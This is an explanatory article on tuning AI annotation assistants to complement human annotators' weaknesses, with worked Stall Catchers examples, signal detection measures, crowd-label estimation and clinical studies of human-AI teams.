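# Complementary human-AI teaming: designing an AI assistant to be accurate where human annotators are weak

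## Error rates, thresholds and what complementarity means

Complementary human-AI teaming means designing AI systems to make up for the errors of the people who work with them. In data annotation, annotators assign labels to images, video or text. An AI assistant recommends a label, and the annotator usually makes the final decision. Developers mostly train assistants to be as accurate as possible on their own. In complementary tuning, the designer first finds out which errors the annotators make most often, then tunes the assistant to be most accurate on those cases, accepting in exchange more errors of a kind that people easily catch. The field's measures come from machine learning and from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies yes/no decisions on uncertain evidence.

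In the online game Stall Catchers, members of the public watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and label each vessel "flowing" or "stalled" to help Alzheimer's research. Suppose a volunteer almost never calls a flowing vessel stalled but overlooks many real stalls. The organisers can give her one of two equally accurate assistants. Like her, one is nearly always right when it flags a stall but misses a fair number. The other finds nearly every stall but raises many false alarms. Which would help her more? In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ask the same question about a diagnostic assistant for doctors, which could flag a disease readily to draw the doctor's attention, or only when the disease is very likely.

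### Four outcomes and five measures

A yes/no label can turn out in four ways. Call a stall the "positive", since it is what the annotators are looking for, and suppose the volunteer labels 100 vessels with this result:

| | Really stalled | Really flowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She labels it stalled** | 30 true positives | 2 false positives | 32 |
| **She labels it flowing** | 20 false negatives | 48 true negatives | 68 |
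| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Five measures follow from the table.

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of actual positives that she labels positive: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The true-negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of actual negatives that she labels negative: 48 of 50, or 96%. The remaining 4% is her false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of items labelled positive that really are positive: 30 of 32, or 94%.
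- Prevalence is the share of all items that are actually positive: 50 of 100, or 50%.
- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: 30 + 48 = 78 of 100, or 78%.

The TPR and the TNR each use a single column of the table, so neither changes when stalls become rarer, provided the vessels are no harder to judge. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they do change. If the same volunteer judges 1,000 vessels of which only 50 are stalled, she still finds 30 stalls, but she also raises 38 false alarms (4% of the 950 flowing vessels), and her precision falls from 94% to 44%. Her accuracy rises to 94%, although her ability has not changed. A person who labelled every vessel "flowing" without watching the videos would score 95%. Google gives the same warning in its machine-learning course for developers, with an example in which 1% of items are positive and a model that always predicts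 "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

### One model, many operating points

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a label, such as an estimated probability that the vessel is stalled, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "stalled". *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, compares these two steps to estimating the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. Many tools set the threshold at 0.5 by default, which is often a poor choice. In the manual's insurance example, the best threshold for the company is about 0.02. Moving the threshold changes the labels but not the model or its scores.

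The effect can be pictured as two overlapping humps on a horizontal line of scores, with low scores on the left and high scores on the right. The left hump holds the scores of the flowing vessels and the right hump those of the stalled vessels. They overlap because some flowing vessels look stalled and vice versa. The threshold is a vertical line, and everything to its right gets the label "stalled". The TPR is the share of the stalled hump to the right of the line, and the TNR is the share of the flowing hump to the left of it. Moving the line left makes the detector catch more stalls but also flag more flowing vessels. Moving it right does the reverse, so neither move improves both rates.

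What would improve both is a greater distance between the humps. Signal detection theory measures this distance, from peak to peak and in standard deviations, and writes it d' ("d-prime"). It is the detector's discrimination. At a d' of zero the humps coincide and the labels are no better than guesses, wherever the threshold stands. In the simplest version of the theory, with two bell curves of equal width, both d' and the position of the threshold follow from the two error rates. The formulas, as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas*, a neuroscience paper, sets them out, are:

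d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The second quantity, c, is the criterion, psychologists' term for a person's internal threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the humps, and positive when the person leans towards "no".

For the volunteer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.04) is −1.75, so her d' is 2.0 and her c is 0.75. She separates stalled from flowing vessels fairly well but needs a lot of evidence before she calls a stall. Her TPR of 60% alone could not show this. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that when people watch for rare targets over long periods, a low detection rate can come from poor discrimination or from a strict criterion, and the false alarms are also needed to tell which. With the same d'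 and a threshold midway between the humps, the volunteer would classify about 84% of each kind of vessel correctly.

Now suppose that the organisers have trained one model, with a d' of about 2.3, and try three thresholds on the same 100 vessels.

| Threshold | Stalls found (of 50) | Flowing vessels cleared (of 50) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 (TPR 72%) | 48 (TNR 96%) | 95% | 84% |
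| Middle | 44 (TPR 88%) | 44 (TNR 88%) | 88% | 88% |
| Low | 48 (TPR 96%) | 36 (TNR 72%) | 77% | 84% |

Each row is an operating point, meaning a detector's TPR and TNR at a chosen threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detector's operating points across all thresholds. The top and bottom rows are the volunteer's two candidate assistants, which are the same trained model set to different thresholds. Inkpen and colleagues describe the balance between the two rates as one of the most common controls practitioners have over a trained model. Moving a threshold takes far less work than training a model with a higher d'.

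The two settings are equally accurate only because half the vessels are stalled. In the batch of 1,000 with 50 stalls, the high threshold would be 95% accurate and the low one 73%, with the same TPR and TNR as before. A claim that two assistants are "equally accurate" is therefore incomplete without the prevalence.

### Helping the person and beating both members

Saying that an AI system "helps" an annotator can mean that the person does better with the assistant than without it, or that the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, which is complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the weaker result human augmentation and the stronger one human-AI synergy, written as HAI > max(H, AI), where HAI, H and AI are the performance of the combination, the human alone and the AI alone.

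An example shows how far apart the two can be. Give the volunteer the low-threshold assistant. Alone she gets 78 vessels right, and the assistant alone gets 84. Suppose that they disagree on 34 vessels:

- The assistant flags 19 of the 20 stalls that she missed.
- It also flags 13 flowing vessels that she had labelled correctly.
- On the other two vessels she sees a stall and the assistant does not. One is a real stall and one is her own false alarm.

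When she reconsiders, she accepts 11 of the 19 correct flags and 8 of the 13 wrong ones, and she keeps her own label on the last two vessels. She now has 41 stalls found and 40 flowing vessels cleared, or 81 correct labels. The assistant has helped her improve on the 78 she got right alone, but the team has not beaten both of its members, because the organisers would have had three more correct labels using the assistant's alone.

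If she had accepted 15 of the correct flags and only 4 of the wrong ones, the team would have scored 89 and beaten both. The assistant is the same in the two cases. As the example shows, a team comes out ahead mainly when each member corrects the other's errors more often than it spoils the other's right answers.

The two goals get mixed up because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, many studies measure only whether the person improved, while most people who discuss the promise of human-AI teams assume that the team beats either member, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. The weaker goal, improving on the person alone, is reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. It also needs less data, since nobody has to test the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later review that updates itself as new studies appear, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone urge evaluators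 to compare the team with both members. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, adds a case where the stronger claim makes no sense. If the outcome is how much a person learns, there is no AI-alone score to beat, so a better result for the person is only augmentation.

Complementarity has limits as a target too. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team loss lower than either member's loss, where "loss" is the error measured on a set of items with known answers. They point out that this definition is purely relative, so a team that is right 58% of the time achieves complementarity if its members are right 55% and 56% of the time, even though all three figures are poor. They also note that it ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort needed to achieve it,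 and that, because it requires the true answers, it describes past performance and cannot guide an annotator working on a new item.

### Advice, deferral and automatic combination

The volunteer took advice and then decided for herself. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts most other ways to combine a person and an AI into three arrangements.

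**Advice with a human decision** is by far the most common arrangement. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan together with a computer's reading of it, then decides. The team's result depends on whether the person can tell right advice from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the arrangement's weak point and names two ways to fail. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as the volunteer did on 8 flowing vessels. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as she did on 8 stalls.

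**Deferral** assigns each item to either the human or the AI to decide. In content moderation, for example, online platforms have a model remove what is obviously prohibited and send ambiguous posts to a person. Under the ideal rule that Nalisnick and colleagues describe, an item goes to the person when her chance of being right about it is higher than the probability the model assigns to its most likely label. Her chance can be higher when she has information that the model lacks, such as a doctor's knowledge of a long-time patient. The rule is hard to apply because the system that sorts the items must predict, for each one, whether the person or the model is more likely to be right.

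**Automatic combination** collects independent labels from the person and the AI, and a fixed rule or statistical model produces the final label. Astronomers have combined volunteers' classifications with a neural network's in this way to identify supernovae. The simplest rules for yes/no labels are to record a positive if either label is positive, or only if both are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, note that the "both" rule may help when prevalence is low, because it cuts false alarms, and the "either" rule when prevalence is high. On the volunteer's 100 vessels, the "either" rule finds 49 stalls and correctly labels 35 vessels as flowing, for 84 right labels, the same as the assistant alone. The "both" rule finds 29 stalls and correctly labels 49 vessels as flowing, for 78, the same as the volunteer alone. These rules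 use only the labels, so they can't reject a false alarm based on the video, even when it plainly shows blood moving. Berger and colleagues study a variant that adds some human judgment by having a second person break the tie when the first person and the AI disagree.

The right tuning for an assistant depends on how its flags are combined with the annotator's. An assistant that over-flags may suit an annotator who can reject its bad flags, but under an "either" rule, where a flag from either one is enough, all the bad flags enter the data.

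### Why the assistant's own accuracy is not enough

The two settings of the model each score 84%, but how much each can help the volunteer depends on whether she and the model make the same errors. If the same vessels are hard for both, all 14 stalls that the high-threshold assistant misses are among the 20 that she misses, so it can point out only 6 that she would have overlooked. The low-threshold assistant can point out 18. If the model's errors are instead independent of hers, the figures are about 14 and 19, and the low threshold has a smaller advantage. Error overlap is the extent to which the human and the AI are wrong on the same items, and it can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

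If the assistant's errors are unrelated to hers, the low threshold also wrongly flags about 13 flowing vessels that she had labelled correctly, compared with about 2 for the high threshold. Her TNR of 96% suggests that she may dismiss most of these flags, but overruling an assistant that has just flagged a vessel is harder than recognising unprompted that the vessel is flowing. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how she responds to flags as well as on what she misses.

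Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*. They observe that the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. They consider a person who accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI is confident and solves the item herself when it is not. The AI's accuracy then affects the team's results only on the items where she relies on it. Improving the model on items she would have solved herself raises its accuracy but does not help the team. If that improvement reduces accuracy on the items she accepts, the team performs worse.

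## Measuring where the annotators are weak

The organisers in the earlier example could compare two settings of one model because they already knew that the volunteer misses stalls and seldom raises a false alarm. With real annotators, the designer has to measure such tendencies, usually through an unaided baseline, a test in which the annotators work without the assistant. The designer gathers items with trusted labels, has the annotators label them, calculates the TPR and TNR of each person and of the group, and then looks for the kinds of item where errors are most common.

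### The unaided baseline

Trusted labels have to rest on better evidence than the annotators have. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used biopsies to confirm the cancers in its mammograms, and at least two further years without cancer to confirm the normal cases. Inkpen and colleagues relied on expert Stall Catchers players who were not in the study and had a true positive rate of 100%.

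Even a few wrong reference labels distort the result when positives are rare. In the batch of 1,000 vessels with 50 stalls, mislabeling 2% of the flowing vessels (19) as "stalled" would raise the number of reference "stalls" to 69. The volunteer would still find 30 real stalls and flag about one of the 19 mislabeled vessels, so her TPR would appear to be 45% instead of 60%.

In the baseline stage of their study, Inkpen and colleagues showed each volunteer 40 videos, half of them stalled, with no AI and no feedback. It is harder to ensure that raters work unaided online. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 paid raters, and for most tasks their instructions did not say whether raters could search the web. They also report that on one dataset their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how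 raters had formatted them, but only 0.08% of the answers in one assisted condition. This difference produced most of that assistance method's apparent advantage on the dataset.

An overall accuracy rate can hide large differences between kinds of item. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, members of the public classified skin lesions, and their accuracy varied greatly with the type of lesion. The average person was right 43% of the time on the test images, but 58% of all labels were right because the more accurate people labelled more. A designer who wants to improve the finished dataset should therefore weight people by how much they label.

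Another way to divide the items is by difficulty. Inkpen and colleagues had a difficulty score for each video, based on how often earlier players had classified it correctly. Such a score should come from people other than the annotators being measured, since otherwise an item counts as hard merely because those annotators got it wrong. The designer can also ask annotators to rate their confidence in each label and calculate the error rate at each confidence level. Errors people make with full confidence are probably the hardest for an assistant to correct.

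### One person or the whole group

Each of these divisions leaves fewer items to calculate from, and there are few to begin with. The standard error of a measured TPR, which is its typical distance from the true value, is √[TPR × (1 − TPR) / n], where n is the number of actual positives. The Stall Catchers volunteers had an average TPR of 57% and each saw 20 stalls in the baseline stage, which gives √(0.57 × 0.43 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A person who scores 57% could easily have a true rate from 35% to 79%.

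If all 58 volunteers had a true TPR of exactly 57%, chance alone would spread their measured rates from about 30% to about 80%, and the organisers might wrongly conclude that some of them needed a different assistant. The difference between a person's two rates is even less certain. For someone whose true accuracy is 57% on stalls and 75% on flowing vessels, the measured gap would average 18 points with a standard error of about 15, so roughly one such person in nine would appear to be better on stalls. Reducing the standard error of one person's TPR to 5 points would take about 100 positives.

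For the group, the same test gives 1,160 judgments of stalled vessels and a standard error of about 1.5 points if the judgments are independent. They are not fully independent, because people differ in skill and many judge the same videos, but even an error three times as large would be too small to explain an 18-point gap. Tuning one assistant to the group can therefore be sound where tuning to individuals is risky, although the assistant will suit anyone with the opposite weakness badly. A compromise is a hierarchical model, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it most for people who have labelled little.

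### When trusted labels are scarce

Often there are few or no trusted labels, but several people have labelled the same items. Comparing each annotator with the majority is a flawed way to measure her errors, because her own vote counts towards the majority and majority voting gives good and bad annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed estimating each annotator's error rates and the correct answers together. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out the steps for doing this with yes/no labels.

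Suppose the volunteer and two colleagues, B and C, each label the same 1,000 vessels, and nobody knows the truth.

1. **Start from the votes.** Each vessel gets a provisional probability of being stalled, equal to the share of the three who called it stalled.
2. **Estimate the rates.** The probabilities add up to 415, so the estimated prevalence is 41.5%. The vessels that the volunteer flagged account for about 250 of the 415, which puts her TPR at 60%. The same sum for flowing vessels puts her TNR at 88%.
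3. **Update the vessels.** Bayes' theorem gives each vessel a new probability, pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]. Here p is the estimated prevalence, a is the chance that the three would give this combination of labels to a stalled vessel, and b is the chance that they would give it to a flowing one.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing.

| Who says "stalled" | Vessels | Probability at the start | After one round | At the end |
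|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 148 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Volunteer and B | 67 | 67% | 77% | 94% |
| Volunteer and C | 66 | 67% | 78% | 95% |
| B and C | 122 | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Volunteer only | 39 | 33% | 27% | 69% |
| B only | 138 | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| C only | 114 | 33% | 24% | 37% |
| Nobody | 306 | 0% | 3% | 6% |

The estimates converge to a prevalence of 50%, with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 96% for the volunteer, 70% and 75% for B, and 70% and 80% for C. (The counts are invented and fit these rates exactly; real data would not.) The volunteer hardly ever flags a flowing vessel, so her flag now outweighs two votes against it. Here a is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054, b is 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.024, and the probability is 0.054 / 0.078, or 69%. Scoring her against the majority label would have overstated her TPR as 70%. The method needs at least three annotators here, because two people's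 labels can't determine five unknowns.

Raykar and colleagues tested an extended version that also trains a classifier. They measured how well its estimated labels ranked cancers above harmless lesions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With one simulated expert and seven simulated novices, it scored 0.967 and majority voting scored 0.872. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, the scores were 0.944 and 0.937. The larger gain is weaker evidence because the simulated readers behaved exactly as the method assumes.

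The method assumes that a person's error rates are the same for every item in a class, and that different people's errors are independent given the true label. Raykar and colleagues concede that neither assumption is quite true, since some radiologists are better at certain lesions and nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer. The second assumption is more dangerous for complementary tuning. If all the annotators miss a faint kind of stall, they agree that those vessels are flowing, and the method counts their agreement as evidence of skill. The estimates then miss the weakness that the designer most needs to find. Checking even a modest random sample of the vessels that nobody flagged would help expose it.

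Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, checked how well the Dawid-Skene model fit five dentists' ratings of about 4,000 dental X-rays. The model predicted too many X-rays on which the dentists were split. Adding a difficulty level for each X-ray brought the predictions much closer to the real votes. GLAD, one of the standard methods listed in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), also includes difficulty, but it gives each annotator a single ability score, so it can't be used to tell whether she is weak on positives or on negatives.

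### Rare positives

In the earlier arithmetic, the volunteer's TPR stayed at 60% when stalls became rare. But real people tend to miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session.

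| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. The difference in false alarms could also be due to chance. But the figures show how a balanced test can mislead a designer. The radiologists looked weaker on healthy patients in the laboratory, which would favour an assistant that avoids false alarms, but at work they were weaker on cancers. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that researchers usually test detection aids on sets with an artificially high share of cancers.

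The main change when targets are rare is that people want more evidence before they say "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of the criterion towards "no" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d'. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest effects. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right.

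*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 803 people labelled skin lesions. The low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. After a block with feedback in which 50% of the lesions were cancers, people were also more willing to say "cancer" in the next block. This matters for the Stall Catchers baseline because volunteers first practised with feedback on 20 videos, half of them stalled. Inkpen and colleagues included the practice partly to override habits from the normal game, where flowing vessels are four times as common as stalled ones. The volunteers may well therefore miss more stalls in the normal game than they did in the test.

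A baseline for real work should therefore have the same prevalence and feedback as that work. Hiding known items in the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did, meets both conditions, but at 1% prevalence it takes 10,000 items to collect 100 positives. Telling annotators how they did on the hidden items would change the performance the designer is trying to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planting known targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses, mainly for the type of target planted.

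### Error overlap with a candidate assistant

The designer has a candidate AI label the same items as the annotators, then records who was right in a two-by-two table. Shi and colleagues did this with 3,957 items chosen for their relevance to overseeing AI, ranging from factual and reasoning questions to judgments of whether an AI system is acting unsafely or deceptively. They used the most common answer of three unaided raters as the human answer, and Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI.

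| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **Humans wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 37.5% × 34.7%, or 13.0%, of the items. They were both wrong on 22.0%. Shi and colleagues call this 9-point difference excess joint error.

Another common measure is error consistency, from *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It takes the share of items on which both parties are right or both are wrong (71.8% here), subtracts the share expected by chance (53.8%), and divides by the largest possible difference (46.2%). The result is 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the measure is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400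 items. It also can't be high when one party is much more accurate than the other, so a low value may reflect unequal skill rather than different errors.

For complementary tuning, the designer needs separate tables for actual positives and actual negatives, because changing the threshold trades errors on one for errors on the other. Both tables change with the threshold, so it helps to store the AI's scores as well as its labels. If annotators will work alone, the tables should use individual answers, because combining three people's answers hides some of their individual errors.

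### Labels without an agreed truth

All of these measurements assume that there is a correct answer. A vessel is either stalled or flowing, but whether a comment is offensive may depend on who reads it. The Dawid-Skene method has the same problem because it assumes that each item has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that the method poorly fits the ratings in DICES, a collection of safety judgments about chatbot conversations. *AGORA* (2026) similarly argues that if quality is a matter of degree, a model with a fixed set of classes is wrong for quality ratings, however many ratings there are.

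An annotator in the minority on such an item may be careless, lack information, or disagree, and we can't tell which from her error rate. In one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the reference answer is the preference of the person who had the conversation. Their raters did not see the earlier conversation, so some of their "errors" may come from the missing context.

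A designer can restore a standard by writing a policy and having trained reviewers apply it. Annotators are then "weak" where they misapply the policy, and an assistant tuned to that weakness will push them towards the answers the policy prescribes. If the purpose is to learn what different people think, it is better to keep all the answers and not correct the disagreement.

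## When a person and an AI together can beat both

Error overlap limits what a team can gain, because neither member can correct an error that both make. If the annotator always keeps her label when the assistant agrees with it, the team can do better or worse than either member alone only on items where their labels differ, so any gain depends on how she resolves those disagreements.

### Human correction and algorithmic correction

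Campagner and colleagues turn this observation into an exact condition. They give each case a three-digit code, which records whether the human's own answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). If the final answer never departs from a shared one, disagreements can end in four ways:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right, AI wrong** | 101: she rightly overrides the AI | 100: she gives up a right answer |
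| **Human wrong, AI right** | 011: she accepts a correction | 010: she wrongly overrides the AI |

The only other possible codes are 111, where everyone is right, and 000, where everyone is wrong. Each accuracy is then the sum of three probabilities:

Team = Pr(111) + Pr(101) + Pr(011)

AI = Pr(111) + Pr(011) + Pr(010)

Human = Pr(111) + Pr(101) + Pr(100)

Subtracting one line from another removes most of the terms:

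Team − AI = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

Team − Human = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

The team beats the AI only if the person overrides it correctly more often than she overrides it wrongly, a condition that Campagner and colleagues call human correction. The team beats the person only if the AI's advice moves her from a wrong answer to a right one more often than from a right answer to a wrong one, which they call algorithmic correction. Complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. When the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

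The Stall Catchers volunteer in the earlier example met only one of the two conditions. She accepted corrections more often than she gave up right answers, but she was right only 6 times when she overrode the assistant and wrong 9 times. In the better version of the example, she met both conditions, with 10 correct overrides and 5 incorrect ones.

A person can accept most of an AI's correct advice, reject most of its wrong advice, and still fail to beat the AI. Suppose she and the AI disagree on 115 items, and the AI is right on 100 of them. She accepts the AI's answer on 60 of those 100 and rejects it on 10 of the 15 where it is wrong. Her overrides lose 40 items and gain 10, so the team gets 30 fewer items right than the AI would have alone.

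Real people sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. Cases where this corrects a shared error (coded 001) add to both differences, and cases where it replaces a shared right answer with a wrong one (coded 110) subtract from both. For the team to beat both the person and the AI, each margin of correction must therefore be larger than Pr(110) − Pr(001).

### Seven clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues applied the codes to seven sets of medical diagnoses. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI, and the other five used a simulated one.

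| Data set | Human | AI | Team | Rightful / wrongful overrides | Corrections accepted / right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
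| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Three of the seven teams (bottom rows) achieved complementarity. Algorithmic correction held in every data set, so the advice always improved on the clinicians' own answers. Human correction failed for the other four teams.

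The knee radiologists rightly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times. They resolved 49% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, while accepting the AI's answer every time would have resolved 56% correctly. In the colorectal experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), the endoscopists' initial answers were right in 58% of the disagreements, and their final answers were right in 69%.

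The ulcerative colitis team succeeded partly because of cases that the simple condition doesn't cover. Clinicians working with the AI got 70 more answers right than they had alone. Of these, 33 came from clinicians accepting the AI's corrections, minus the right answers they gave up when the AI was wrong. The other 37 came from clinicians switching to the right answer when both they and the AI had been wrong, minus the right answers they abandoned when the AI was also right.

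The tally of three in seven is less firm than it looks. The small-bowel team fell short of the AI by 21 answers out of 4,480, a difference that chance could easily produce. The number of cases is also unclear. The percentages do follow from the counts, but several totals don't match the numbers of readers and images in the paper:

| Data set | Readers × images | Expected answers | Answers in the counts |
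|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 × 120 | 1,440 | 1,548 |
| ECG | 21 × 20 | 420 | 840 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 × 12 | 84 | 288 |
| Colorectal lesions | 21 × 504 | 10,584 | 10,580 |

The colorectal total is four answers short. The ECG total is exactly double, perhaps because the readers could revise their answer twice, once after the advice and once after an explanation of it. The other two mismatches have no obvious cause. *Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, lists 14 radiologists for the knee study, which would make 1,680 answers, still not 1,548. The three remaining endoscopy sets shared a pool of 274 clinicians, and the paper does not give the number in each.

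For the knee study, the discrepancy affects the conclusion. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the study's teams beat both the radiologists and the AI. Radiologists who answered first and then saw the AI's advice scored 84% to 85%. When the advice came with a heat map of the image regions behind it, they scored 73% to 80%. Averaged over the 12 radiologists, these figures come to about 81%, slightly above the AI's 80%, but the later counts give 77%, which is below it. The colorectal result is better evidence because it has far more answers and its total nearly matches.

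### The dominance trap

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four data sets without complementarity and less accurate in the three with it, though only by a point for the X-rays. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern the dominance trap. They suggest that a strong AI can prevent complementarity by discouraging people from correcting its errors, and warn designers about users who rely on it too much.

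Their counts suggest that clinicians in the four unsuccessful data sets suffered mainly from under-reliance instead. Clinicians who had been right gave in to wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time. The endoscopists in the successful colorectal study gave in to wrong advice more often (36% of the time) but rejected correct advice only 23% of the time.

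Part of the trap is simple arithmetic. The more often the AI is right in a disagreement, the more selective a person's overrides must be. This shows in a comparison of the ECG readers with the ulcerative colitis clinicians:

| | ECG | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when they were right | 86% | 78% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right | 59% | 66% |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI was right | 68% | 45% |
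| Human correction | No | Yes |

The ECG readers were better than the colitis clinicians at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They failed the test because the AI was right in about two-thirds of their disagreements with it, so even a moderate rate of wrong overrides added more errors than the correct ones removed. The colitis clinicians' AI, however, was right in fewer than half of its disagreements with them.

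The procedure may also have contributed, because all seven studies asked people to commit to an answer first, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given. In the original ECG experiment, a separate group of readers saw the AI's answer before giving their own. They scored 82% to 83%, compared with 63% to 69% for those who answered first, although the AI was right only 70% of the time. The readers who saw the AI's answer first recorded no earlier answer, so their cases have no three-digit codes, and we can't tell how they gained so much.

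A more accurate AI can therefore raise a complementary team's accuracy and still leave the team less accurate than the AI alone. If a designer only wants correct labels, this is a reason to consider using the AI's labels directly rather than to keep the AI weak.

### Why calibration is not enough

Clinicians and annotators who work with an AI have to resolve disagreements with it without knowing who is right. One way is for the person and the AI to each state how confident they are, and to follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this rule is not guaranteed to be safe even when both are perfectly calibrated. Calibrated means that when a team member gives items a 60% chance of being positive, for example, 60% of those items are positive.

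An example with two batches of 150 vessels shows the problem. The volunteer and the assistant each put a vessel's chance of being stalled at either 60% or 30%. Their estimates are the same in both batches, and the only difference is which vessels are actually stalled.

| Volunteer's estimate | Assistant's estimate | Vessels | Stalled in batch A | Stalled in batch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
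| 60% | 30% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 0 | 20 |

Both members are perfectly calibrated in both batches. For instance, the volunteer gives 50 vessels in each batch a 60% chance of being stalled, and 30 of them are. If each member labels a vessel "stalled" whenever their estimate is above 50%, each is right on 100 of the 150 vessels, or 67%, in either batch.

If the more confident member decides, every disagreement ends in "flowing", because an estimate of 30% amounts to 70% confidence that the vessel is flowing, which is higher than 60% confidence that it is stalled. In batch B this rule gets 110 vessels right (73%), more than either member. In batch A it gets only 70 right (47%), fewer than either member. Averaging the two estimates gives the same labels, so it also fails in batch A.

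Peng and colleagues show that a more sophisticated formula cannot solve this problem. They consider every fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes/no label, and they call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate member on any task. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that a reliable rule must, in effect, always follow the same member, so any rule that really combines the two will do worse than both on some task.

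Calibration describes each member separately. A calibrated volunteer who is 95% sure about each of 100 vessels is wrong on five of them, and the assistant may disagree with her on all five. Her 95% is correct on average but is a poor guide to her accuracy on the vessels where they disagree, which are the only ones where the choice between them matters.

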